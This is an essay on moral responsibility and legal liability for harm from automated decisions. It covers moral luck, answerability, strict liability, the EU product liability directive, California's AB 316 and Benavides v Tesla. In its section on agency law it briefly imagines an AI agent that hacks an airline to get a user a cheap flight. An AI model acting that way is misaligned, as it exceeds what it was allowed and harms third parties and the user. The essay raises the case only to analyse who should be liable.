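The misread letter was bad luck for the officer as well as for the claimant. Her colleagues read their files no more carefully than she did, but they happened not to receive an ambiguous letter. It would seem unfair to blame her more than them because of the control principle, on which the tracking claim rests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) formulates it as the principle that people are open to moral judgement only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors under their control. If two people differ only in ways that neither of them controls, nobody should judge one more harshly than the other.

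### Two careless drivers

Ordinary judgement often breaks this principle. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel describes a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs out and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child runs out, he has only a little negligence to blame himself for, although he was exactly as negligent. Most people would also blame a driver who killed a child far more than an equally negligent driver who got home safely, even though the two differ only in where a child happened to be.

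Nagel calls it moral luck when people judge someone morally for something that depends significantly on factors beyond his control. The law has the same puzzle. Zipursky, in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, points out that criminal law has historically punished a murderer more severely than a would-be murderer whose shot happens to miss, and that a negligent driver who injures nobody is not liable in tort.

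Suppose two benefits officers each approve a drafted refusal without opening the file. Few drafts are wrong, so such carelessness is almost always harmless. One officer's refusal turns out to be correct, but the other's is wrong and ruins a claimant.

The modest version of the tracking claim allows people to blame the unlucky officer for the claimant's ruin, because she could have foreseen that an unread refusal might be wrong and could have opened the file. The version on which responsibility rises with information, competence and control is harder to defend. It implies that the two officers are equally responsible, since they had the same amount of all three, and many people would disagree.

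### How far luck reaches

The obvious way to save the control principle is to judge people only for what they intend. Kant thought a good will would keep its full worth even if it achieved nothing. Adam Smith agreed that praise and blame belong to intentions, though he admitted that results greatly affect people's feelings. Judging only intentions removes resultant luck, which is luck in how one's actions turn out.

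But luck also affects what people intend. Nagel imagines a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and led a quiet, harmless life there. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. This is circumstantial luck, or luck in the situations people face. Sceptics about blame emphasise that people's characters and choices also depend on factors they do not control. Nagel thinks that if nobody may judge people for anything luck influenced, the area of legitimate moral judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point".

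The tracking claim can avoid this result if its defenders give up the control principle in its unlimited form. The philosopher David Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose well depends on the probabilities at the time, not on whether the ball goes in. For Enoch, what matters is how she acted in the circumstances she was given. Nobody chooses those circumstances, so circumstantial luck remains. Under the tracking claim, someone's responsibility similarly depends on what she did with the information, competence and control she had. An officer who has ten minutes for each file is not to blame for shortcuts she would have taken if she had only one minute.

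Robert Hartman doubts that anyone can accept circumstantial luck and reject resultant luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines three people who plan a murder. One sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, another fires but hits a passing bird, and the third kills her victim. Hartman thinks the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird, although only luck separates them, and he argues by analogy that the one who hit the bird is less blameworthy than the killer. But the sneeze probably makes no difference to blame, since all three had decided to kill and were about to do it. The man in Argentina is different because he never decided to harm anyone.

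### Explaining the difference away

Michael Zimmerman, who also defends the regress argument about ignorance, distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver who kills a child is responsible for a death as well as for neglecting his brakes, so he is responsible for more things than the other driver, but he is not more blameworthy. Likewise, the unlucky officer is responsible for a claimant's ruin and the lucky one is not, but they are equally blameworthy.

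Zimmerman extends this idea to circumstances. If the man in Argentina would freely have done what a camp officer did, he is as blameworthy as the officer, although there is nothing he is blameworthy for. Nathan Hanna objects with the example of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated in a country like Nazi Germany, but it is hard to believe she is as culpable as people who actually collaborated. Defenders of the tracking claim can still apply the distinction between scope and degree to results alone, because the distinction does not depend on this extension.

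Results may also seem to matter because they are evidence of how careless someone was. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, is one of several philosophers who explain the appearance of moral luck this way, and he denies that what people deserve depends on luck in outcomes. Suppose half of the officers read their files and catch half of the errors, while the rest read nothing and catch none. A wrongful refusal is then twice as likely to come from a careless officer as from a careful one, so learning of one raises the probability that the officer who handled it was careless from 50% to 67%. This evidence is modest, and it adds nothing if the computer's log already shows that the officer never opened the file.

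Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery support this explanation. Participants who compared two scenarios that differed only in their outcomes tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. This effect, like hindsight bias, is a danger for any inquiry, because its members usually examine only the case that went wrong. The experiments weaken the argument that moral luck must exist because everyone believes in it, though they cannot settle whether results ought to matter.

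Michael Otsuka defends a limited form of moral luck. He thinks nobody is blameworthy unless she could have avoided all blame, but someone who knowingly takes a bad risk may be more blameworthy if it turns out badly. On this view, the officer who misread "MS" is not blameworthy, and Otsuka gives up only the idea that equal foresight and control mean equal blame. As evidence, he says that someone whose dog was killed by a reckless driver may reasonably resent the driver more than an owner whose dog escaped would. But the first owner has more to resent the driver for, so the example fits Zimmerman's view about as well.

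### Taking the credit and the discredit

In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal scholar Tony Honoré (1998) defends outcome responsibility, a kind of responsibility that does not involve blame. On his theory, people own the results of their actions, including those they neither intended nor foresaw. Acting is partly taking a chance, and whoever acts gains credit if things go well and discredit if they go badly. Owning a bad result may require no more than acknowledging it, apologising and trying to put it right. For example, someone who accidentally trips a stranger should help him up.

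One of Honoré's reasons is that people's sense of who they are consists largely of what they have done. His example is Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. In detention, Havel wrote what he thought was a clever letter asking for his release, and unintentionally came close to saying what the authorities wanted to hear. They released him and used the letter to discredit him. For about five years he blamed the mistake on circumstances before he accepted it as his own.

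Honoré's other reason is fairness. People who control a situation are entitled to any benefit from it, so they must also bear the risk of loss. This argument works well against the director of the benefits agency, because if she takes credit for the fall in wrongful refusals, she can't deny all responsibility for those that remain.

It works less well as a general argument for outcome responsibility, because someone could consistently refuse both credit and discredit for luck. The director might ask for praise only for choosing sensibly on the evidence she had. Honoré rejects this view as too narrowly concerned with effort, because he thinks what people do includes the results as well as what they try to do.

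The officer is a harder test because she risks discredit with little chance of credit. Nobody congratulates her for approving thousands of correct refusals, but she could lose her job over one conspicuous mistake. The savings go to the agency. Honoré's principle of fairness therefore hardly covers her, since she controls little and gains little. The claimant, who did not choose the system either, has an even stronger complaint if she must bear the loss. The principle makes the agency and the developer responsible instead, much as the expected-benefit condition in Gong's rule does.

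Honoré does discuss people who earn more discredit than credit, though mainly those who persistently go astray. He says that they still gain protection, because other people are responsible for harming them, and that they need to see their actions as their own, not see themselves as objects to which things happen. The protection is worth little to the officer unless someone holds her manager responsible for the quota. The second point is more convincing, since a conscientious officer might well rather own an honest mistake than hear that she was only part of a machine. But this gives her a reason to acknowledge the refusal, not to bear its consequences.

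Responsibility for bad results may not need to depend on credit for good ones. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends responsibility without fault only for bad outcomes and thinks good outcomes need a rather different discussion. This approach seems more promising for people like the officer, whose successes go unnoticed.

### The faultless lorry driver

In the 1976 paper that Nagel was replying to, Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone may regret the child's death, but the driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, regret about his own part in it, often with a wish to make amends. Other people sympathise with him, and Williams thinks their sympathy presupposes that he has a special relation to the death even though he was not at fault. Nagel does not count this as moral luck because the driver, though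 he will feel terrible, has nothing to reproach himself for.

Most people would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and drove on. Susan Wolf's explanation is that he would lack a virtue that has no name, the willingness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one is not responsible for them. She compares it to generosity because both involve giving more than justice requires. If she is correct, the child's parents may hope for an explanation from the driver but are not entitled to one.

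Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the parents do have a right to an answer. On his account of strict moral answerability, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that kind. It is "strict" because she need not have been at fault. The driver caused the death, and every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents, so he must explain what happened and assure the parents that he took care, even if they already know this. He can simply say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. Unlike strict liability in law, strict answerability does not by itself make anyone pay or suffer a penalty.

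Kiener builds his argument on John Gardner's claim that when someone fails to act on a reason, even justifiably, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had a reason to take their children to the beach today, but did not, have a reason to take them tomorrow, make up for it in some other way, or at least apologise.

The driver took precautions and hit someone anyway. Kiener therefore asks what the next best thing would be for him to do. The driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the parents and hurt them further. By answering them, he recognises that they have a claim on him. Kiener concludes that answering is at least part of the next best thing. He offers this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

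Kiener's argument is weakest where it applies Gardner's claim to the driver. Kiener accepts that the driver met every reasonable expectation of care. If the driver's only obligation was to take care, he fulfilled it, and no unmet reason persists. Kiener could reply that the driver also had a reason not to kill anybody, and that he failed to conform to it. But someone who accepts the control principle may deny that people have reasons to succeed as well as reasons to try.

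The observation about disrespect does not depend on Gardner's view, though Wolf can explain it too. If a passenger in the lorry shrugged off the death, she would be unkind, but the parents could not demand that she justify the driving, as they could of the driver. This suggests that the driver owes them something more specific than kindness, which favours Kiener's view.

David Shoemaker reaches the opposite verdict. He thinks whether people are answerable depends on the quality of their judgement. As Kiener reports his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if she still endorses her reason for acting, or if it makes sense for her to review and change how she made the decision. The lorry driver had no reason to hit a child, and he has nothing to change, so Shoemaker holds that he is not answerable. The case of the officer who misread "MS" is less clear. She can start looking up ambiguous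 abbreviations after the appeal, but she learned that she needed to only from the appeal itself.

The two views differ less in practice than in theory, because nobody knows at first whether a driver or an officer was at fault, and asking them is one of the main ways to find out. Kiener and Shoemaker disagree mainly about what someone still owes once everybody knows she was careful. Kiener seems right about the driver, because the parents may need to hear from him. His view is less convincing for people whose contribution was small and distant, such as an engineer who worked on one of the lorry's sensors.

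### Too many people to ask

Kiener imagines a fatal accident with an autonomous vehicle. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the vehicle's user all contributed to it, and all had an obligation to guard against accidents. Kiener therefore holds each of them answerable, even if none was at fault. He calls this "responsibility abundance", in contrast to the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.

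Kiener's conditions do exclude some people. The benefits agency's electricity supplier contributes to every refusal but has no duty to guard against wrongful ones. The claimant's doctor contributed by writing "MS", but it is doubtful that doctors have a duty to foresee how a benefits system will read their letters. Kiener also excludes anyone whose contribution was only a backup. In his example, Dan's settings make a car speed up and crash, but a fault in Carol's safety system would have caused the crash if Dan's settings had not. Only Dan has to answer for the crash. Someone should still ask Carol about her system, because its fault could cause another crash.

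How much each person contributed can be hard to say. Sara Bernstein proposes that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, and compares two pairs of assassins. In the first pair, either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the second, both were necessary. The first pair contribute more if causing something means transferring energy to it, but the second pair contribute more if it means making a difference. Matthew Talbert finds it implausible that blame should depend on a theory of causation, and concludes that causal contribution and outcomes do not affect how blameworthy people are. For Kiener, a person is either answerable or not, but a larger contribution can strengthen her obligation to answer and can be a reason to approach her first.

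Abundance creates a dilemma, because demanding an answer from everyone is impractical, but Kiener thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If fifty agencies used the benefits system and each wrongly refused 100 people a year, every engineer who contributed to the fault would owe 5,000 people an answer every year.

Kiener suggests that people could volunteer to be responsible. He acknowledges the objection that nobody can create responsibility simply by declaring it. But if many people are already answerable, the responsibility already exists, and a volunteer only gives others permission to direct their demands at her. They then do her no injustice by singling her out. The agency's director could volunteer in this way. However, the people with the most to explain may be the least likely to come forward. Kiener (2025) develops his view in the book *Moral responsibility and artificial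 intelligence*, drawing on legal ideas such as reverse burdens of proof, which require a defendant to prove something in his own defence.

Singling people out is also less arbitrary than Kiener suggests, because there can be good reasons to ask some people first. The claimant wants to know why the agency refused her. The developer can find out how the system interpreted the letter, the officer can say what she saw, and the director can explain why the agency accepted the error rate. Someone who knows none of this can only apologize. Information and control are therefore sensible grounds for deciding whom to ask, even if people can owe an answer without them.

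Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, places the gap in accountability and active responsibility rather than culpability. This is close to where Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility. Both could be right if accountability requires someone to actually give an account, because dozens of people may owe the claimant an answer while each waits for another to reply.

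### If the claim governs only blame

Suppose the tracking claim applies to blame but not to answerability. The officer who misread "MS" is then not to blame, but she still owes the claimant an explanation. This makes the claim narrower, since people can be responsible in one sense for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. It still rules out punishing or resenting the officer for bad luck, which is the protection that matters most to her.

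Kiener thinks a fair practice of answering for harm might remove the need for blame, unless the answers show that somebody was at fault. It is sensible to ask for answers before blaming anyone, but this would not have made blame unnecessary in the Robodebt case, where some officials gave false explanations. The practice depends on honest answers, and people may not give them unless they fear being blamed for lying.

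Answerability and blame are also hard to separate in practice. A request for an explanation can sound like an accusation, and an officer who fears for her job may answer defensively. The claimant may take an apology as an admission of guilt. If only the officer has to answer, because her name is on the letter, she can become a moral crumple zone even if nobody formally blames her. Separating answerability from blame therefore protects her only if her superiors and the developer have to answer too.

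Kiener's own conditions also bring back foresight, competence and control. He bases answerability on prospective obligations, and says that people's specific obligations depend on their role and on the skills they have or can be expected to have. An officer with one minute for each file cannot be obliged to find an error that takes ten minutes to find. She must still answer the claimant under the general obligation that Kiener gives everyone involved, but she only has to explain what she did in that minute, and her manager has to explain why she had no more time.

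## Legal liability without foresight, and its effect on incentives

An explanation would not compensate the woman whose doctor wrote "MS" for her loss. If everyone involved took reasonable care, negligence law leaves her to bear it herself. In some areas, however, the law makes people pay for harm they did not foresee, and even for harm someone else caused. These rules conflict with the tracking claim if it is meant to cover liability as well as blame.

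### Paying without being at fault

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through disused mine shafts underneath and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had not known about the shafts, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are.

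These rules keep a limited role for foreseeability. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole. The tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the solvent was spilled. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), an American company's blasting frightened mink on a farm two miles away, and the mink killed their young. The company was not strictly liable because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting unusually dangerous.

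Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the dry dock it was in, and the dock flooded. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable although it could not have foreseen this particular act, because sailors crossing the dock might foreseeably damage it somehow. In negligence law, Friendly explained, foreseeable risks are those that should lead a person to take precautions. An employer is also liable for risks characteristic of its business, even if it could have taken no precaution against them.

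Product liability began to move away from fault after *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The Supreme Court of California ruled for her on the basis of negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor wanted manufacturers to be liable for injuries caused by defective products regardless of fault. He argued that manufacturers can anticipate some hazards, insure against the rest and spread the cost among their customers, while an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it. The court adopted the rule he proposed in 1963, and the European Community adopted a similar one in 1985.

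### Compensation and fairness

The need for compensation does not determine who should pay it. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries from a public fund, regardless of fault, and has barred most lawsuits over those injuries. Every country could do the same if compensation were the only goal.

A second argument is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for its accidents, an idea that also underlies Honoré's and Gong's proposals. It does not easily cover a benefits agency, which makes no profit. Friendly's version, which bases liability on an activity's characteristic risks, is better because a public body's activities can also have such risks. Wrongful refusals, for example, are a characteristic risk of deciding claims.

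The legal theorist George Fletcher gave a different account of fairness in 1972. Drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks, so it is reasonable to make them pay only when they are at fault. A pilot whose plane falls on a house exposed the householder to a risk that the householder never posed to him, so he should pay even if he flew well. Claimants likewise pose no comparable danger to the agency or the developer, so it is fairer to make the agency or the developer pay than to leave the loss with the claimant.

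### Care and the amount of activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that people can prevent accidents by being more careful or by doing less of the dangerous activity. Negligence law encourages only more care. A careful driver pays nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he has no reason to consider them when he decides whether to make a trip. A court could in theory ask whether the trip was worth the risk, but it would have to know how much each trip was worth to him.

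Suppose a company takes reasonable care, but its automated delivery vans still cause an average of £2 in accident losses per trip. The company earns £5 from a trip in town and £1 from a trip to a remote farm. Under a negligence rule, it makes both trips, although each farm delivery earns only £1 and costs other people £2. Under strict liability, it would lose £1 on each farm delivery, so it would stop making them.

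Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because pedestrians have less financial reason to avoid walking where the vans drive if the company always pays. Shavell showed that no liability rule of this kind leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity. His argument for strict liability is therefore most convincing where victims can do little to avoid the risk, as with benefits claimants, who can hardly avoid dealing with the agency.

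The argument is closer to the tracking claim than it first appears, because the company knows the rate of accidents and decides how many trips to make, even though it cannot foresee which pedestrian a van will hit. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. In effect, whoever writes the rule considers information and control in advance, so courts need not examine them again in every case.

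### The incentive to stay ignorant

A rule that makes a firm liable only for defects it knew about gives it a reason not to look for them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a firm's new system has a defect, which would cause £1,000,000 of harm. A test costing £20,000 would reliably reveal the defect, and a repair would cost £50,000. If the firm tests, it expects to spend £20,000 + 0.1 × £50,000 = £25,000. If it does not, the expected harm is 0.1 × £1,000,000 = £100,000. Testing is therefore worthwhile for society, but the law determines whether it is also worthwhile for the firm.

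| The firm is liable for | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm from defects (strict liability) | £100,000 | £25,000 | Test |
| Defects it knew about | £0 | £25,000 | Do not test |
| Defects it should have known about, if courts always recognise that the test was worthwhile | £100,000 | £25,000 | Test |
| Defects it should have known about, if courts recognise this one time in five | £20,000 | £25,000 | Do not test |

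Under the second rule, the test can only cost the firm money, because if the firm finds a defect, it must either pay for a repair or become liable for the harm. The American doctrine of wilful ignorance would probably not help, because it requires a high probability and 10% is too low.

Making the firm liable for what it should have known removes this reward for ignorance only if courts can tell that it should have tested. If p is the probability of a defect, the test is worthwhile when 20,000 + 50,000p is less than 1,000,000p, or when p is above about 2.1%. A court would therefore have to decide, perhaps years later, whether a sensible engineer would have put the risk above that figure. The firm has most of the evidence, and because it never ran the test, there is no result to find. Skipping the test is cheaper for the firm if it expects courts to find it negligent less than a quarter of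 the time.

Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove that the test was worthwhile, but she must still prove that the system was defective and caused her loss. If 40% of claimants can prove this, the firm's expected liability is £40,000 and it runs the test. If only half of those claimants could also prove that the firm should have tested, its expected liability under the negligence rule would be £20,000 and it would not run the test.

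Strict liability also fails to motivate firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with assets of £200,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from not testing is £20,000, less than the £25,000 cost of testing. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can help if insurers require the test or charge more to firms that skip it.

### Unfairness, overdeterrence and uninsurable risks

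Strict liability makes a firm that did everything right pay as much as a careless one, which would be a serious injustice if paying meant accepting blame. But a firm that knows the rule in advance can raise its prices, buy insurance or leave the market, so it has some of the freedom to plan that Hart wanted the law to protect. The benefits officer has none of these options, so it would be unfair to make her personally liable for every wrongful refusal, and much worse to convict her of a crime without fault.

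Strict liability can also deter useful activities, especially if they benefit people other than those who pay for them. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never receive it. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led two of its three American manufacturers to stop making it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Later research cast doubt on whether the vaccine had caused the brain damage many families had sued over. In 1986, Congress restricted lawsuits and set up a compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose.

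The same problem arises if the law makes someone pay for a new technology's mistakes but not for those of the method it replaces. The benefits agency's old method wrongly refused 300 claimants a year, which cost them £8,000 each, or £2.4 million in total, but they probably could not sue. The new system wrongly refuses 100 a year, at a total cost of £800,000. If the developer had to pay this and passed the cost on, the price would rise by £8 for each of the 100,000 files, and the agency might go back to the method that harmed more people. Making the agency pay for every wrongful refusal, however it arose, would avoid this.

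Some risks may be impossible to insure. An insurer can cover 1,000 firms that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 million in a given year. If their risks are independent, it can expect about one claim a year, and more than five only about once in 1,700 years. If all 1,000 firms rely on the same model and that model fails, the insurer owes £1 billion at once. Nuclear power poses a similar problem, which international conventions address by making the operator strictly liable, requiring it to have insurance, and allowing countries to limit how much it must pay.

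### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) covers products that enter the market or first come into use from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

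Under the directive, software is a product whether people install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its ability to keep learning and its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include users' lapses of concentration. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, the EU therefore rejects the excuse Matthias thought makers of learning machines would have, that they could not predict what their machines would do.

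The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. According to the European Union's preamble, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. The firm that skipped the £20,000 test therefore could not use this defence, and a court would not have to decide whether the test was worth its price. The defence still depends on how the defect is described. If a developer knows that its system misreads two letters in a thousand, a claimant will say that the defect was known, and the developer will reply that nobody could have discovered this particular misreading.

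Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that probably arose after the product went on sale, but the directive limits this defence for software. A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains in control of the product, and is liable for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety. It is not liable if the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer has supplied. This comes close to practical control, because liability depends on whether the manufacturer could still have fixed the product.

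Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. In the testing example, a rule that lets more claimants succeed gives the firm a stronger reason to test. Firms might keep fewer records to avoid disclosing them, but they gain less from ignorance when liability does not depend on what they knew.

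The directive would do little for the woman who lost her benefits. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability. She could claim if the refusal had made her clinically depressed, but not merely because she lost her income and her home.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with claims like hers. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any type of damage that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and such claims still depend on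 national law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into their own law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Countries may, within limits, abolish the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

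A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises an April hearing at which an industry representative warned that the draft could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business. A consumer group criticised the draft for not requiring third parties to disclose evidence. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to require this, but the Bundestag later added the requirement. Courts can now order suppliers and software companies outside the lawsuit to disclose what they know, which should help when several companies each have part of the information.

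Britain may follow. On 8 October, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it has not introduced strict liability. The bar, enacted by AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

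The law leaves other defences in place. In amendments that September, the California Legislature (2025) clarified that a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The plaintiff must still establish liability on some other ground, such as a lack of ordinary care.

A developer therefore may not argue in court that the system made its own decision, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the system would do. The two arguments will sometimes rely on the same facts, but the distinction is still sensible and fits the tracking claim. A system's autonomy does not by itself show what its developer knew or could have done, so a developer who could have predicted and prevented the harm is not excused merely because the machine acted alone.

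### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them watching the road, and exaggerated what the system could do. McGee said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

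In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together, these sums are Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

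Juries do not explain their percentages, but both sides' arguments concerned foresight and control. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, or by stopping before he searched for his dropped phone. Tesla could not have foreseen that he would drop it, but it could foresee that some drivers would stop paying attention, and it could have limited where Autopilot worked. The jury could hold both responsible, whereas prosecutors in Tempe charged only the driver.

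The compensation and the $200 million in punitive damages also have different legal bases. Product liability does not require fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The punitive damages are therefore based on blame, so the claim that responsibility should follow foresight, competence and control applies to them much more directly than to the compensation.

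Under the new European Union directive, the driver's fault would not reduce what the manufacturer owed bystanders. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone she is responsible for, can do that. If a court in the EU found the car defective and assessed the same losses, the manufacturer would owe all $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The EU rule protects victims when the driver cannot pay, but it follows shares of responsibility less closely than Florida's does.

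The verdict is not final. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla had asked the trial judge to overturn it. She upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, business groups filed a brief opposing the punitive award and any legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of those groups, listed the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

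### Treating AI systems as agents

Some legal scholars would extend the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading on a retail website. The user does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the system must report back, or whether it may delegate work to another system. Agency law has long dealt with similar questions about human agents' authority and loyalty. But Kolt thinks the law's usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may fail with systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

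Other scholars draw an analogy with vicarious liability. Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that the person or organization behind an AI system should be liable for it, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Mihailis Diamantis proposed in 2023 that corporations should answer for algorithms that they control and benefit from. For companies that already pay for their employees' mistakes, this would remove an incentive to replace employees with software to escape liability.

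The analogy is imperfect because an employer normally pays only if the employee did something wrong, and a machine cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions", would apply objective standards of behaviour to them, so a court could ask whether a reasonable person would have acted as the system did. In the "MS" case, that test would leave the claimant without compensation, because a reasonable officer would have read the letter the same way. She would need a rule that makes the agency or the developer pay however well the system performed.

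Comparing machines with people can also penalise a safer machine. If a court considers only the disputed decision, it will find fault with the system for a mistake no person would make, even if human officers would have harmed more people overall.

It is also unclear who should count as the principal, the person the system acts for. In American law, a principal has the right to control what the agent does. The user of an AI system chooses its task, but the developer largely determines how the system carries it out and can change this with an update. If a user asks for a cheap flight and the system hacks an airline to get one, it would be odd to hold him liable as if he had employed a dishonest travel agent. He could neither foresee the hacking nor retrain the system, while the developer could at least have tested for such behaviour. If he told the system to get the ticket by any means, his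 objection to being held liable is much weaker.

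## Duties assigned before the decision

The benefits officer did not set her own quota, and the traveller did not train the AI agent that hacks an airline for him. Other people decided, often long before, how much these two would know and be able to do. Under the most demanding version of the tracking claim, those people must give others information, competence, time and authority before assigning them responsibility.

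### Why later responsibility depends on earlier duties

English law punishes parents whose children do not attend school regularly. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), uses this offence to show how prospective responsibilities help determine retrospective ones. A mother must answer for her son's truancy only because she was already responsible for making sure he went to school. A neighbour who saw the boy in the park could also have foreseen that he would miss his lessons, and perhaps could have sent him back, but nobody prosecutes her. Foresight and control are therefore not enough to settle who must answer for a harm, because bystanders often have both.

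Duff's principle does not determine whether the earlier duty was fair. The mother cannot defend herself by showing that she told her son to go to school and punished him when he didn't. Duff asks whether the law should be so strict. She can walk a six-year-old to the school gate, but she has much less control over a fifteen-year-old who leaves by the back door.

Taken alone, the principle would let an institution make anyone responsible for anything by writing it into a job description. The benefits manager could write "Officers shall ensure that no wrongful refusal leaves this agency" and use it to blame the officer after the claimant is ruined. Requiring that a duty come with the means to fulfil it prevents this. If the manager gives the officer a task she cannot perform, her failure is not a reason to blame her.

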